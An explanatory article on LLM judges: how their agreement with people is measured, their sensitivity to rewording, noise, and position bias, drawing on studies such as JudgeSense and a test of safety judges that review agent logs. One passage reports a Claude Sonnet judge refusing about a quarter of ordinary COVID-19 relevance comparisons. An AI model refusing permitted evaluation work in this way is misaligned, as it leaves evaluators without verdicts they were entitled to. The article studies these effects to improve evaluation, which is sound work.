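# Prompt sensitivity and preference bias in LLM judges, and prompt optimisation as a remedy

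## What an LLM judge is and how its verdicts are checked

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) asked to score a text or choose the better of two texts, usually written by another language model. Developers use LLM judges because human readers are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, match human opinion poorly on open-ended writing. However, merely rewording the instruction can change a judge's verdicts, and a judge can favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. Prompt optimisation, an automatic search over wordings, is one proposed remedy for both problems.

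LLM judges now do much of the grading in AI development. For the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 difficult user questions with a baseline model's answers (*Replacing Judges with Juries*, 2024). Judges are also used for public leaderboards and for training reward models, which produce the score that a model is then trained to raise (Yagubyan, *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026). In safety evaluation, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used three models to check chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their agreement with a human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A faulty judge misranks models on a leaderboard, and it can do more damage in training, because the model learns whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

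### Origins in 2023

Two papers from 2023 made the practice common. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and compared GPT-4's votes on models' answers with about 3,000 votes collected from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 score summaries against written criteria. The scores had a correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.192 for a standard word-overlap metric.

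Both teams also reported biases. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers containing lists by repeating the list items in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher scores than human-written ones, even when human readers preferred the human-written ones. They warned that models could reinforce their own tendencies if such scores were used as a reward signal.

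These figures are out of date. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, and found almost no correlation (below 0.011 for every judge) between the difference in the answers' length and the verdict. Measuring correlation on ordinary answers is a less demanding test than deliberately padding them, so judges may still have some bias towards padded answers.

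### The judge prompt and its parts

A short prompt for comparing two summaries could look like this. A program fills the slots in curly brackets afresh for each comparison.

```
Compare two summaries of the news article below.
The better summary gets the facts right and covers the main points.
Choose A or B. Ties are not allowed.
Reply with the letter only.
```

Article: {article}
Response A: {one summary}
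Response B: {the other summary}
```

The first line is the instruction, which sets the task, and the next line gives the criteria. The scale (A or B, no ties) determines which verdicts are possible, and the output format determines how the judge must write its verdict. These four components and their order make up the judge prompt, which is everything the judge receives except the texts under evaluation. Moving the criteria below the two summaries would produce a different judge prompt, even if the wording stayed the same.

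Each part can vary. *PopAlign* (2024) uses a five-step scale from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". The MT-Bench prompt allows a tie and has the judge write a short explanation before the verdict. *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings matched human ratings better when it had to explain them than when it returned only a number. If this also holds for comparisons, the one-letter format above is easier to parse but produces somewhat worse verdicts.

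### Comparing two answers or scoring one

The example is pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two responses and names the better one. In pointwise judging, it sees one response and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. Pointwise judging suits jobs that need an absolute standard, such as marking schoolwork against a rubric. It also needs far fewer judgments when many models are compared, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs per question, and fifty make 1,225.

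The argument for pairwise comparison is that comparing two texts is easier than rating one. In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) first tried to correct pointwise scores by rescaling them to match the overall distribution of human scores. The average gap between judge and human scores fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on a set of stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on a set of summaries. They concluded that the judge applied different standards from people, that rescaling cannot fix this, and that the difference shrinks when the judge only compares texts.

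Pairwise judging does not always match human ratings better than pointwise scoring. *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats on two small open models. With Llama-3 8B, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.35 for both formats. With Mistral 7B, it was 0.18 for pairwise judging and 0.27 for pointwise scoring. Forcing a choice can also produce a winner when pointwise scores show no clear difference. Yagubyan gave two OpenAI models pairs of strong answers whose average pointwise scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. When asked to compare the same answers, the models still mostly picked one.

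Whatever the question format, evaluators have to extract a verdict from the model's output. A simple way is to search the generated text for the letter or number, but this fails when the judge refuses, rambles or ignores the format. In *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), most of the 25 judges nearly always kept to the format, but one Claude Sonnet model gave unusable output on 22% of its relevance comparisons.

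The other way skips the text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. With access to those numbers, an evaluator can simply check whether A or B is more probable at the point where the verdict belongs, as Zhou and colleagues do. For a pointwise score, G-Eval weights each possible rating $s_i$ by its probability:

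$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

If the judge assigns probability 0.1 to a rating of 2, 0.5 to 3 and 0.4 to 4, the score is 0.2 + 1.5 + 1.6 = 3.3, where the plain method would record a 3. Decimal scores help because judges tend to repeat the same whole number, which leaves many texts tied. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, so G-Eval sampled 20 answers and estimated the probabilities from how often each rating appeared.

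### Measuring agreement with people

Human agreement means how closely a judge's verdicts match human judgements. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. (Papers also call it exact match or raw agreement.)

Accuracy flatters a judge when one label is much commoner than the other. Suppose people mark 90 of 100 chatbot replies as safe and 10 as unsafe. A judge also marks 90 as safe, but it catches only 4 of the 10 unsafe replies and wrongly flags 6 safe ones. Its accuracy is 88%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

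$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.88, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides assigned labels at random in the same proportions, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. If both labels were equally common, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) uses the customary names for ranges of kappa: "fair" from 0.2 to 0.4, "moderate" from 0.4 to 0.6, and "substantial" above 0.6.

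Accuracy and kappa are hard to compare when they treat ties differently. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with about 85% accuracy on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance alone cannot explain it, since 85% accuracy with two balanced labels gives a kappa of 0.70. The more likely cause is that their accuracy figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. The original MT-Bench results are consistent with this explanation. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement where random verdicts would reach 33%, which gives a kappa of 0.49. A reader therefore needs to know how ties were handled before comparing either figure with another paper's.

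For scores, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which asks whether judge and human put the texts in the same order. It runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Take five summaries on a ten-point scale:

| Summary | Human score | Judge score | Human rank | Judge rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

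When no scores tie, the correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a text's two ranks and $n$ is the number of texts. Only the top two texts have swapped places, so $\sum d^2$ is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Despite this seemingly excellent result, the judge marks every summary too low. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between judge and human scores, is (3 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 2 points. This hardly matters for ranking systems, but with a pass mark of 5, the judge fails two summaries that people would pass. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, therefore reports all three measures: rank correlation for ordering systems, mean absolute error for strictness, and kappa for the pass/fail decision.

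All of these numbers depend on who supplied the human labels. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measured an average kappa of 0.801 between its annotators, so a judge that scores near 0.8 on that task agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Agreement can be near-perfect on narrow labelling tasks. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 sorted 720 responses into three categories with a kappa of 0.978, although a single author supplied all the human labels.

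### Noise, sensitivity, bias and error

A low agreement figure does not show what went wrong. In the earlier prompt for comparing summaries, suppose human readers prefer the summary in slot A.

A judge given the same prompt ten times might answer A eight times and B twice. This random variation is called noise. It is measured by repeat agreement, which is how often the judge gives the same verdict when it receives an identical prompt twice. An 80/20 split gives a repeat agreement of 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Most noise comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Across Yagubyan's 29 questions, with 50 repeats each, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. At temperature zero, the figure dropped to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

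The judge might answer A almost every time under the original prompt, but B almost every time when the first line is changed to "Decide which of these two summaries is better". This dependence on wording is called prompt sensitivity, and repeating either prompt would not reveal it. In JudgeSense, Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating every time it was given an identical prompt, but its ratings under two wordings matched on only 67% of items.

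Preference bias shows up over many comparisons. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of summaries, and a coin toss decides which summary in each pair goes in slot A and which in slot B. The better summary should land in slot A about half the time. If the judge picks A 140 times, its preference distribution (the share of verdicts going to each option) is 70/30, and something other than quality is affecting its verdicts. Here the cause is position bias, a tendency to favour the response in a particular position. A tendency to favour longer answers is also a preference bias, but it would leave the distribution near 50/50 because the coin toss puts the longer summary in each slot about equally often.

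Last, suppose the summary in slot B gives the wrong date for the event, and the judge misses the mistake. The judge picks that summary on every repeat, under every wording and whichever slot it is in. This is plain error, and because the verdicts are consistent, only a comparison with human labels or known facts will catch it.

A judge can therefore be perfectly stable and still wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a judge that makes the same mistakes under both wordings would get a perfect score on their own stability measure. Norman and colleagues found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B, whose repeat reliability was above 0.95 even though its verdicts split roughly 69/31 between the two positions.

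Two wordings of a judge's prompt can also be equally accurate and still disagree often. If each gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 pairs, but their errors have no pair in common, they contradict each other on 40 pairs. Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better overall may never notice, but it matters to someone who uses each verdict to reward a model or block a reply, because 40% of those decisions depend on the phrasing.

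## Measuring how much rewording changes the verdicts

To measure prompt sensitivity, an evaluator writes several versions of an instruction, checks that they all ask for the same thing, and sends each one to the judge twice. The evaluator then compares agreement across the wordings with agreement between identical repeats. Without the repeats, a judge that gives different verdicts on the same prompt would look sensitive to wording.

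### Writing equivalent instructions

To measure the effect of rewording, researchers change the judge's instruction and keep the evaluated texts the same. For example, JudgeSense, a benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, pairs the instruction "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." with "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

A judge could reasonably hold "factually correct" to a stricter standard than "accurate", even though the two look interchangeable. It would then be answering two slightly different questions, and the evaluator would record two defensible answers as instability. Someone therefore has to check that the paired wordings mean the same thing, and researchers have done so with varying care. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to confirm that both instructions in a pair request the same set of answers and that neither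 asks the question in reverse, but no person or model independently rated whether their forty pairs match in meaning. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each judge prompt and asked three people to rate how far each pair called for the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, so some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning.

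The strictest check comes from safety evaluation, where a judge reads a written policy and a log of an AI agent's actions, then decides whether the agent behaved safely. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the policy and accepted a new version only if three annotators all agreed that it preserved six properties, including the exceptions, the burden of proof and the amount of risk that counts as a violation. On the first attempt, 97% of the rewordings passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

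### Subtracting the judge's own noise

The evaluator now sends every item to the judge four times, twice under each wording, with the model, settings and texts unchanged. Paraphrase agreement is the share of items on which the two wordings produce the same verdict. Repeat agreement compares each wording with its own repeat and averages the two results. The JudgeSense measure is the difference between them:

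$$\Delta = A_{\text{paraphrase}} - A_{\text{repeat}}$$

A negative value means that rewording costs agreement beyond the judge's ordinary noise, and the size of the drop is the loss.

Suppose a judge picks A with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other. The agreement rates are:

- across the two wordings: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58
- first wording repeated: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82
- second wording repeated: 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

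Repeat agreement averages 0.67 across the two wordings, so rewording lowers agreement by 0.09. Both wordings need a repeat, because repeating only the first would show a loss of 0.24 and repeating only the second would show a gain of 0.06.

The loss on an item also equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, here ½(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.09. It is above zero whenever the wording shifts the probabilities at all, so a nonzero loss proves little. The loss matters only if it is large enough to affect someone's decisions.

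Low repeat agreement makes a judge look less sensitive to wording than it is. Suppose the new wording moves the judge from 60/40 in favour of A to 60/40 in favour of B. At temperature zero, a judge in principle always gives the more probable verdict, so it answers A every time under one wording and B every time under the other. The loss on that item is 1, the maximum. If the judge instead samples its answers according to those probabilities, repeat agreement is 0.52, paraphrase agreement is 0.48, and the loss is 0.04. The wording has the same effect on the model's probabilities in both cases, but the sampling judge's loss is small because its repeat agreement is already low.

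Measuring at temperature zero has a drawback too. It would miss the earlier shift in A's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, because A remains the more probable verdict under both wordings. A loss near zero is reassuring only if repeat agreement is high, and even then the judge may give its verdict a lower probability under one wording than under the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret any result with repeat agreement below 0.90, which excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task.

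The evaluator also has to decide what to do with output that contains no verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues count unreadable output as disagreement but leave out refusals, reasoning that a judge that declines to answer has not contradicted itself. This distinction matters for the Claude Sonnet model discussed earlier, which gave unreadable answers and also refused about a quarter of the relevance comparisons, which concerned COVID-19 research. Claude Haiku refused none. Sonnet's output was unreadable 33% of the time under one set of wordings and 12% under the other, so much of its apparent sensitivity was a formatting problem. How the evaluator treats unreadable answers can greatly change the result. For Gemini 3 Flash, Weng and colleagues report that rewording changed 7.6% of safety verdicts beyond noise if they ignore unreadable answers, and 26.6% if they count each one as a changed verdict.

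### What JudgeSense found

The corrected 2026 version of JudgeSense contains 880 items from datasets that people had already labelled. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 25 judges on it, all but one at temperature zero, and averaged the losses for each task:

| Task | What the judge decides | Items | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 250 | 0.181 |
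| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct | 250 | 0.057 |
| Preference | Which of two responses is better | 130 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better fits a query | 250 | 0.034 |

On factuality, then, rewording changed about 6 more verdicts per 100 than simply asking again did. On coherence it changed 18.

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. All four averages exceed that, but the 25 judges are not independent. Seven come from Alibaba, and models from one vendor share training data and methods, so they probably share weaknesses too. When the researchers grouped the judges by vendor, the margins of error grew by 40 to 60%, and only coherence and factuality clearly exceeded the threshold, with preference narrowly missing. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since the researchers set it after seeing the first judge's results,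 and at 0.05 only coherence would have passed.

Most of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. A small shift in a judge's assessment can turn a borderline 3 into a 4, and most of the changes were by a single point. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, still about a third larger than on factuality. A different cutoff would have given a somewhat different figure.

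This does not make two-way verdicts more trustworthy. A judge whose confidence in A drops from 95% to 55% still answers A, but the same drop might well change its rating on a five-point scale. The low loss on relevance could mean that judges are stable when they compare passages, or that a choice between two letters is too coarse to reveal their instability. JudgeSense cannot separate the two explanations.

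The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of task. Among judges with high enough repeat agreement, the loss on coherence ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Stability did not consistently improve with size in Qwen3, the one family that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested at three sizes. The models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044 on factuality, and 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036 on relevance. Three models from one family are too few to rule out a benefit from scale, and the study included no OpenAI judges and few of the largest models from other companies.

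The software that runs the judge also affects the results. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through direct calls to the model and through an agent harness, a program that runs a model as an agent. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, paraphrase agreement fell from 0.79 with direct calls to 0.56 with the harness, so the verdicts became much less dependable. Repeat agreement fell further, from 1.00 to 0.68, so the measured loss, which is the difference between the two rates, shrank from 0.21 to 0.12. Someone who looked only at the loss would have wrongly concluded that the harness made the judge more stable. The remedy is to run the test in the same software that will run the judge, and to report both agreement rates alongside the loss.

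### Lessons from the withdrawn version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of JudgeSense after review. They report that the correct answer came first in every pairwise item, so a judge that always answered A would have looked perfectly accurate and perfectly stable. Most judges did get a perfect stability score. The new version presents each pair in both orders, which is also the standard way to detect position bias.

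One factuality instruction asked whether the response contained errors, so NO meant the response was accurate. In the other instructions, YES meant it was accurate. A judge that answered both correctly was therefore counted as contradicting itself. The problem was noticeable because every judge appeared to change its verdict at nearly the same rate. Real sensitivity varies from model to model, so a uniform rate suggests a fault in the test.

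The first version also used only three judges, all from Anthropic. These judges behaved alike, and the researchers concluded that the task affects stability more than the judge does. They retracted that conclusion after finding that judges from other vendors differed widely.

Rebuilding the benchmark introduced new mistakes. The program rotated through the instructions in step with the alternation of true and false statements, so an item's pair of instructions revealed its answer. Some responses appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels, so a consistent judge would be marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items. A later step balanced the items so that the longer response won half the time, but it left one half with much closer human votes than the other. A judge that struggled with close calls would therefore have looked biased about length.

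All of these errors had passed the existing checks. The researchers found them by asking how well a rule could score without understanding the task. On the final benchmark, always answering A scores 50%, picking the longer text scores 48% on relevance and 51% on preference, and picking the passage that shares more words with the query scores 54%. If any such rule had scored well above chance, a judge could also have done so without understanding the task.

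### Repeats settle the noise but not the wording

An evaluator who finds a judge noisy can ask it several times and take the majority verdict. Yagubyan worked out how many repeats this takes, using the 50 verdicts collected for each of 29 questions at the default temperature. A single verdict matched the majority of the 50 about 87% of the time. Three repeats raised this to 90%, and eleven to 95%. The less stable half of the questions needed fifteen repeats to reach 90%. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so ordinary comparisons should need fewer repeats.

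Repeating a prompt more times gives a more reliable majority verdict only for that wording. Yagubyan also wrote a second prompt and ran both prompts 20 times on each of ten questions with each of two OpenAI judges. The two prompts produced different majority verdicts in 5 of the 20 combinations of question and judge (25%).

That figure is rough. With 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%, and the real uncertainty is greater because both judges saw the same ten questions. Noise probably accounts for one or two of the five changes, since a majority of 20 verdicts still differs from the majority of 50 about 3% of the time. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, which may change how a judge works as well as how the request is worded. The experiment shows that changing the prompt can overturn a well-established majority, but not how often rewording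 alone would do so.

Spreading the repeats over several wordings deals with both problems. Subasic and colleagues averaged a judge's scores over five wordings and compared the result with human scores on three datasets. The correlation was 0.54 or 0.55 on each dataset, against 0.42 to 0.49 with the original prompt alone. They did not test averaging five repeats of a single wording, so some of the improvement may come from having five scores instead of one.

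### Effects on rankings

Subasic and colleagues tested five judges on a wider range of tasks, from checking answers against a reference to rating how interesting a chatbot's reply is. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of labels. Kappa was 0.89 across five identical runs near temperature zero, but only 0.40 across five different wordings (averaged over judges and tasks). They also quote 0.24, which may include disagreement between judges. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.40 means a pair of wordings gives the same verdict on 70% of items.

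This effect is much larger than the one in JudgeSense. The rewordings were looser, many of the questions were matters of taste, and some used a ten-point scale, all of which should increase disagreement. The judges were also mostly mid-sized or older models, such as GPT-4o. Agreement was highest, at 0.69, when the judge only had to decide whether an answer followed from the evidence provided.

Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation with human scores. On the three datasets with human scores, the best of the five wordings beat the original prompt by at most 0.02. This is the case described earlier, where two prompts are equally accurate but make mistakes on different items. The small gain also suggests that choosing among a few paraphrases will not make a judge much more accurate. However, Zhou and colleagues based their prompt search on the opposite observation, that equivalent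 instructions can produce judgments that differ considerably in how well they match human ratings.

Model rankings were less robust than the average correlations. Subasic and colleagues had a judge score four models on 100 questions under each of the five wordings. When the judge checked factual answers from the question-answering dataset SQuAD, GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to last. When it rated everyday dialogue, the ranking was the same under every wording, even though individual verdicts were less stable on open-ended answers than on factual ones. The factual ranking probably changed more because strong models score almost equally on easy factual questions, so a few changed verdicts can reorder them. To test a leaderboard, an evaluator therefore needs to rebuild the ranking under each wording and check whether the order holds.

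### Effects on safety verdicts

Weng and colleagues made the same correction for noise when they reworded safety policies. They ran the original prompt three times at temperature zero, measured how often verdicts changed between those runs, and subtracted that rate from the rate of change under a reworded policy.

| Judge | Verdicts changed on an identical repeat | Additional changes under a reworded policy |
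|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4 mini's verdict changes were noise. Without the subtraction, it would look almost as sensitive to wording as DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the test, showed no effect from rewording.

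Some rewordings changed more verdicts than others. The researchers moved exceptions from within the rules to a section at the start, without changing what they allowed. This alone changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond noise and 6.4% of Claude Haiku's. For Gemini, changes in sentence structure had the largest effect, at 10.4%. Replacing words with synonyms had little effect except on Gemini.

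As a control, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly taking the policy's content into account. This change had at least three times the effect of the worst rewording, so the results do not support the researchers' conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". The smaller effect of rewording can still be serious if a single verdict decides whether an agent may continue.

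They also report that between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases under an equivalent policy, where nothing should have changed. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 31%. This count includes noise, and that model's verdicts were no less stable under rewording than under repetition, so its 31% reflects randomness more than wording.

The results also depended on the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive under the main policy but the most sensitive when the researchers repeated the test with a different one. A published sensitivity score is therefore a weak guide to how sensitive a judge will be with other criteria.

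### Prompts written by different people

Researchers building the same judge will write prompts that differ in more than wording. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, gave the same guidelines to 15 people with experience in search research and to 15 language models. Each wrote three prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query: one for a yes/no verdict, one for a grade from 0 to 3, and one for a comparison of two passages. Arabzadeh and Clarke removed the unusable prompts and tried the remaining 72 on three judges.

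With GPT-4o as the judge and yes/no verdicts, the prompts written by models averaged a kappa of 0.43 with human labels, and their kappas varied little (a standard deviation of about 0.05). The prompts written by people averaged 0.27, with a standard deviation of about 0.31. This wide spread suggests that some human-written prompts worked well while others failed almost completely, perhaps because of how they specified the output. No prompt was the best for all three judges.

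Arabzadeh and Clarke describe grading as the most sensitive of the three formats, but in their results the variance is larger for yes/no verdicts and comparisons. Grading looks stable partly because some judges were bad at it under every prompt. Mistral 7B's grades had almost no agreement with human grades under any prompt, so its average kappa stayed close to zero and varied little.

In this experiment, unlike in JudgeSense, the prompts differed in content as well as phrasing, and the researchers mainly compared verdicts with human labels. That comparison misses changed verdicts when new mistakes cancel out corrected ones.

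### Whether the sensitivity is an artefact

The main challenge to this line of research comes from Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in language models generally is due to rigid scoring. Benchmarks often grade answers by matching words or by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to fixed options. If the reference answer is "50 years" and a model writes "Fifty years", one common method gives it half marks. A new prompt can therefore lower a model's score by changing how it phrases its answers, even if the answers are no worse.

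The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of each question prompt, and graded the answers both by fixed rules and with an LLM judge. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation across prompts of 0.28 with the rules and 0.005 with the judge. The ranking of four open models was also steadier with the judge, with an average rank correlation between prompts of 0.92, compared with 0.30 with the rules. Human graders confirmed that the correctness of the answers changed little across prompts. On mathematics problems, where the rules could recognise equivalent expressions, the two grading methods were equally stable, which supports the view that crude rules cause the instability.

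This is good evidence that LLM judges reduce one source of error. It does not show that the judges themselves are stable, because Hua and colleagues reworded only the prompts for the models under test, not the judge prompt. Their judge also had the easy task of deciding whether an answer matched a reference. Subasic and colleagues did reword a judge prompt for a similar task, scoring answers from 1 to 5 against a reference. Agreement between wordings averaged 0.47, higher than the 0.28 for open-ended answers but far below the 0.89 for identical runs.

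The objection could still apply to research on judges if reading verdicts rigidly makes the judges look unstable. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that they read verdicts strictly and allow only a few possible answers. That does not fully answer a complaint about strictness, particularly since they count unreadable output as disagreement. On coherence, fewer than 1% of any judge's answers were unreadable, so formatting cannot explain the loss there, which was the largest in the study. On relevance, several judges gave unreadable answers 5% of the time or more, so part of the small loss on that task may well be an artefact.

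### Borderline cases and human annotators

Rewording a prompt can change a judge's verdict more easily when the judge is almost evenly divided between two verdicts than when it is 99% sure of one, because a smaller shift in probability is enough. In *ProSA* (2024), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues found that, for language models generally, performance depended less on the prompt when the model was more confident in its output. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that in text classification, a model's labels generally vary more between prompts on texts that human coders disagree about, although the strength and even the direction of the relationship depend on the model.

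Borderline cases explain only part of the effect. When Weng and colleagues restricted their analysis to clear-cut cases, rewording the policy still changed verdicts beyond noise for all four of the smaller judges. The affected cases also differed between judges. For any two judges, rewording changed both verdicts in fewer than a fifth of the cases where it changed either. There should have been more overlap if the difficulty lay mainly in the cases. An evaluator therefore has to run the rewordings on the specific judge to find its fragile verdicts, rather than just look for hard cases.

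People's answers also depend on how a question is phrased, so it would be unfair to expect perfect stability from a model. Subasic and colleagues gave their reworded instructions to ten experienced annotators, whose agreement was between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the measure. The LLM judges scored 0.40 on the measure that gave 0.80 for people. The human score also reflects differences of opinion between individuals, whereas each LLM judge was compared only with itself, so the gap in sensitivity to wording is probably larger than the gap between these scores.

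*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested which changes to an instruction people react to. Separate groups of annotators saw ten versions of an instruction to rate how offensive a text was or name the emotion in it, and five open models were given the same versions. The study measured how far each new version shifted the distribution of answers away from the original, where 0 means no shift. The average shift was 0.22 for the models and 0.32 for the annotators, but the models' shifts varied greatly between versions, while the annotators' were nearly the same for every version.

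The higher average does not mean that people are more sensitive. Each version had only ten human answers per text, against 100 from each model, and small samples differ by chance. The researchers did not give the original instruction to a second group, so there is no human equivalent of repeat agreement. The shift was nearly constant, which suggests that most of it was noise.

Some versions did have a statistically detectable effect on people's answers. Using a different set of labels affected both tasks, and adding definitions or reversing the order of the labels affected offensiveness ratings. A minor change of conjunction had no detectable effect on either task. Most of the changes that affected answers arguably altered the question itself, which suggests testing rewordings on people as well as on the judge. If a rewording also changes the answers of a reasonably large group of people,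 the two instructions may not be equivalent, and the judge should not be faulted for treating them differently.

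## Detecting and cancelling a lean towards one answer position

Rewording an instruction may slightly change the question, but swapping the order of two responses cannot change which is better. If the order affects the verdict, the judge is at fault. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge and found they could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions just by choosing the order of the answers.

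Position bias is easier to correct than sensitivity to wording, because a pair has only two orders and the evaluator can try both.

### Two tests for position bias

The test that needs fewer verdicts takes one per pair and counts the A verdicts, as in the earlier example of 200 pairs in random order. The order is randomised because a 70% share of A verdicts could otherwise mean that slot A always held the better model's answers. With random order, a judge that ignores position would pick A between 86 and 114 times in about 95% of such tests, so the 140 A verdicts in that example are clear evidence of bias. The judge's net lean is the gap between its share of A verdicts and 50%.

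The swap test sends every pair of responses to the judge twice, once in each order. A judge that answers A both times, or B both times, has picked a different response each time. This is a reversal, and the reversal rate is the share of pairs on which it occurs.

A judge can have a high reversal rate and no net lean. Here are three invented judges, each tested on 100 pairs in both orders:

| Judge | Same response wins twice | A both times | B both times | Reversal rate | Share of A verdicts |
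|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 50% |
| Erratic | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40% | 50% |
| Leaning | 60 | 38 | 2 | 40% | 68% |

When the same response wins twice, the pair adds one A verdict and one B verdict, so only reversals can tilt the total. With $n$ pairs:

$$\text{share of A} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{n_{AA} - n_{BB}}{2n}$$

For the leaning judge this gives 0.5 + 36/200 = 0.68. The erratic judge reverses just as often, but its reversals cancel out, so an evaluator who counted only A verdicts would find nothing wrong.

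Some reversals are noise. The earlier judge with an 80/20 split disagrees with its own repeat 32% of the time, so it would reverse just as often after a swap even with no position bias. The evaluator therefore needs to compare swaps with identical repeats, as with rewording.

### Position bias across judges

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran the swap test on 15 judges. On the MT-Bench questions, each judge compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's answers and could not declare a tie. The researchers report the direction of the bias on a scale from −1 (always the first response) to 1 (always the second). Their formula looks elaborate, but it simplifies to the share of pairs with two B verdicts minus the share with two A verdicts, so the underlying counts are easy to recover:

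| Judge | Reversal rate | A both times | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 18% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 12% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30% | 4% | 26% |

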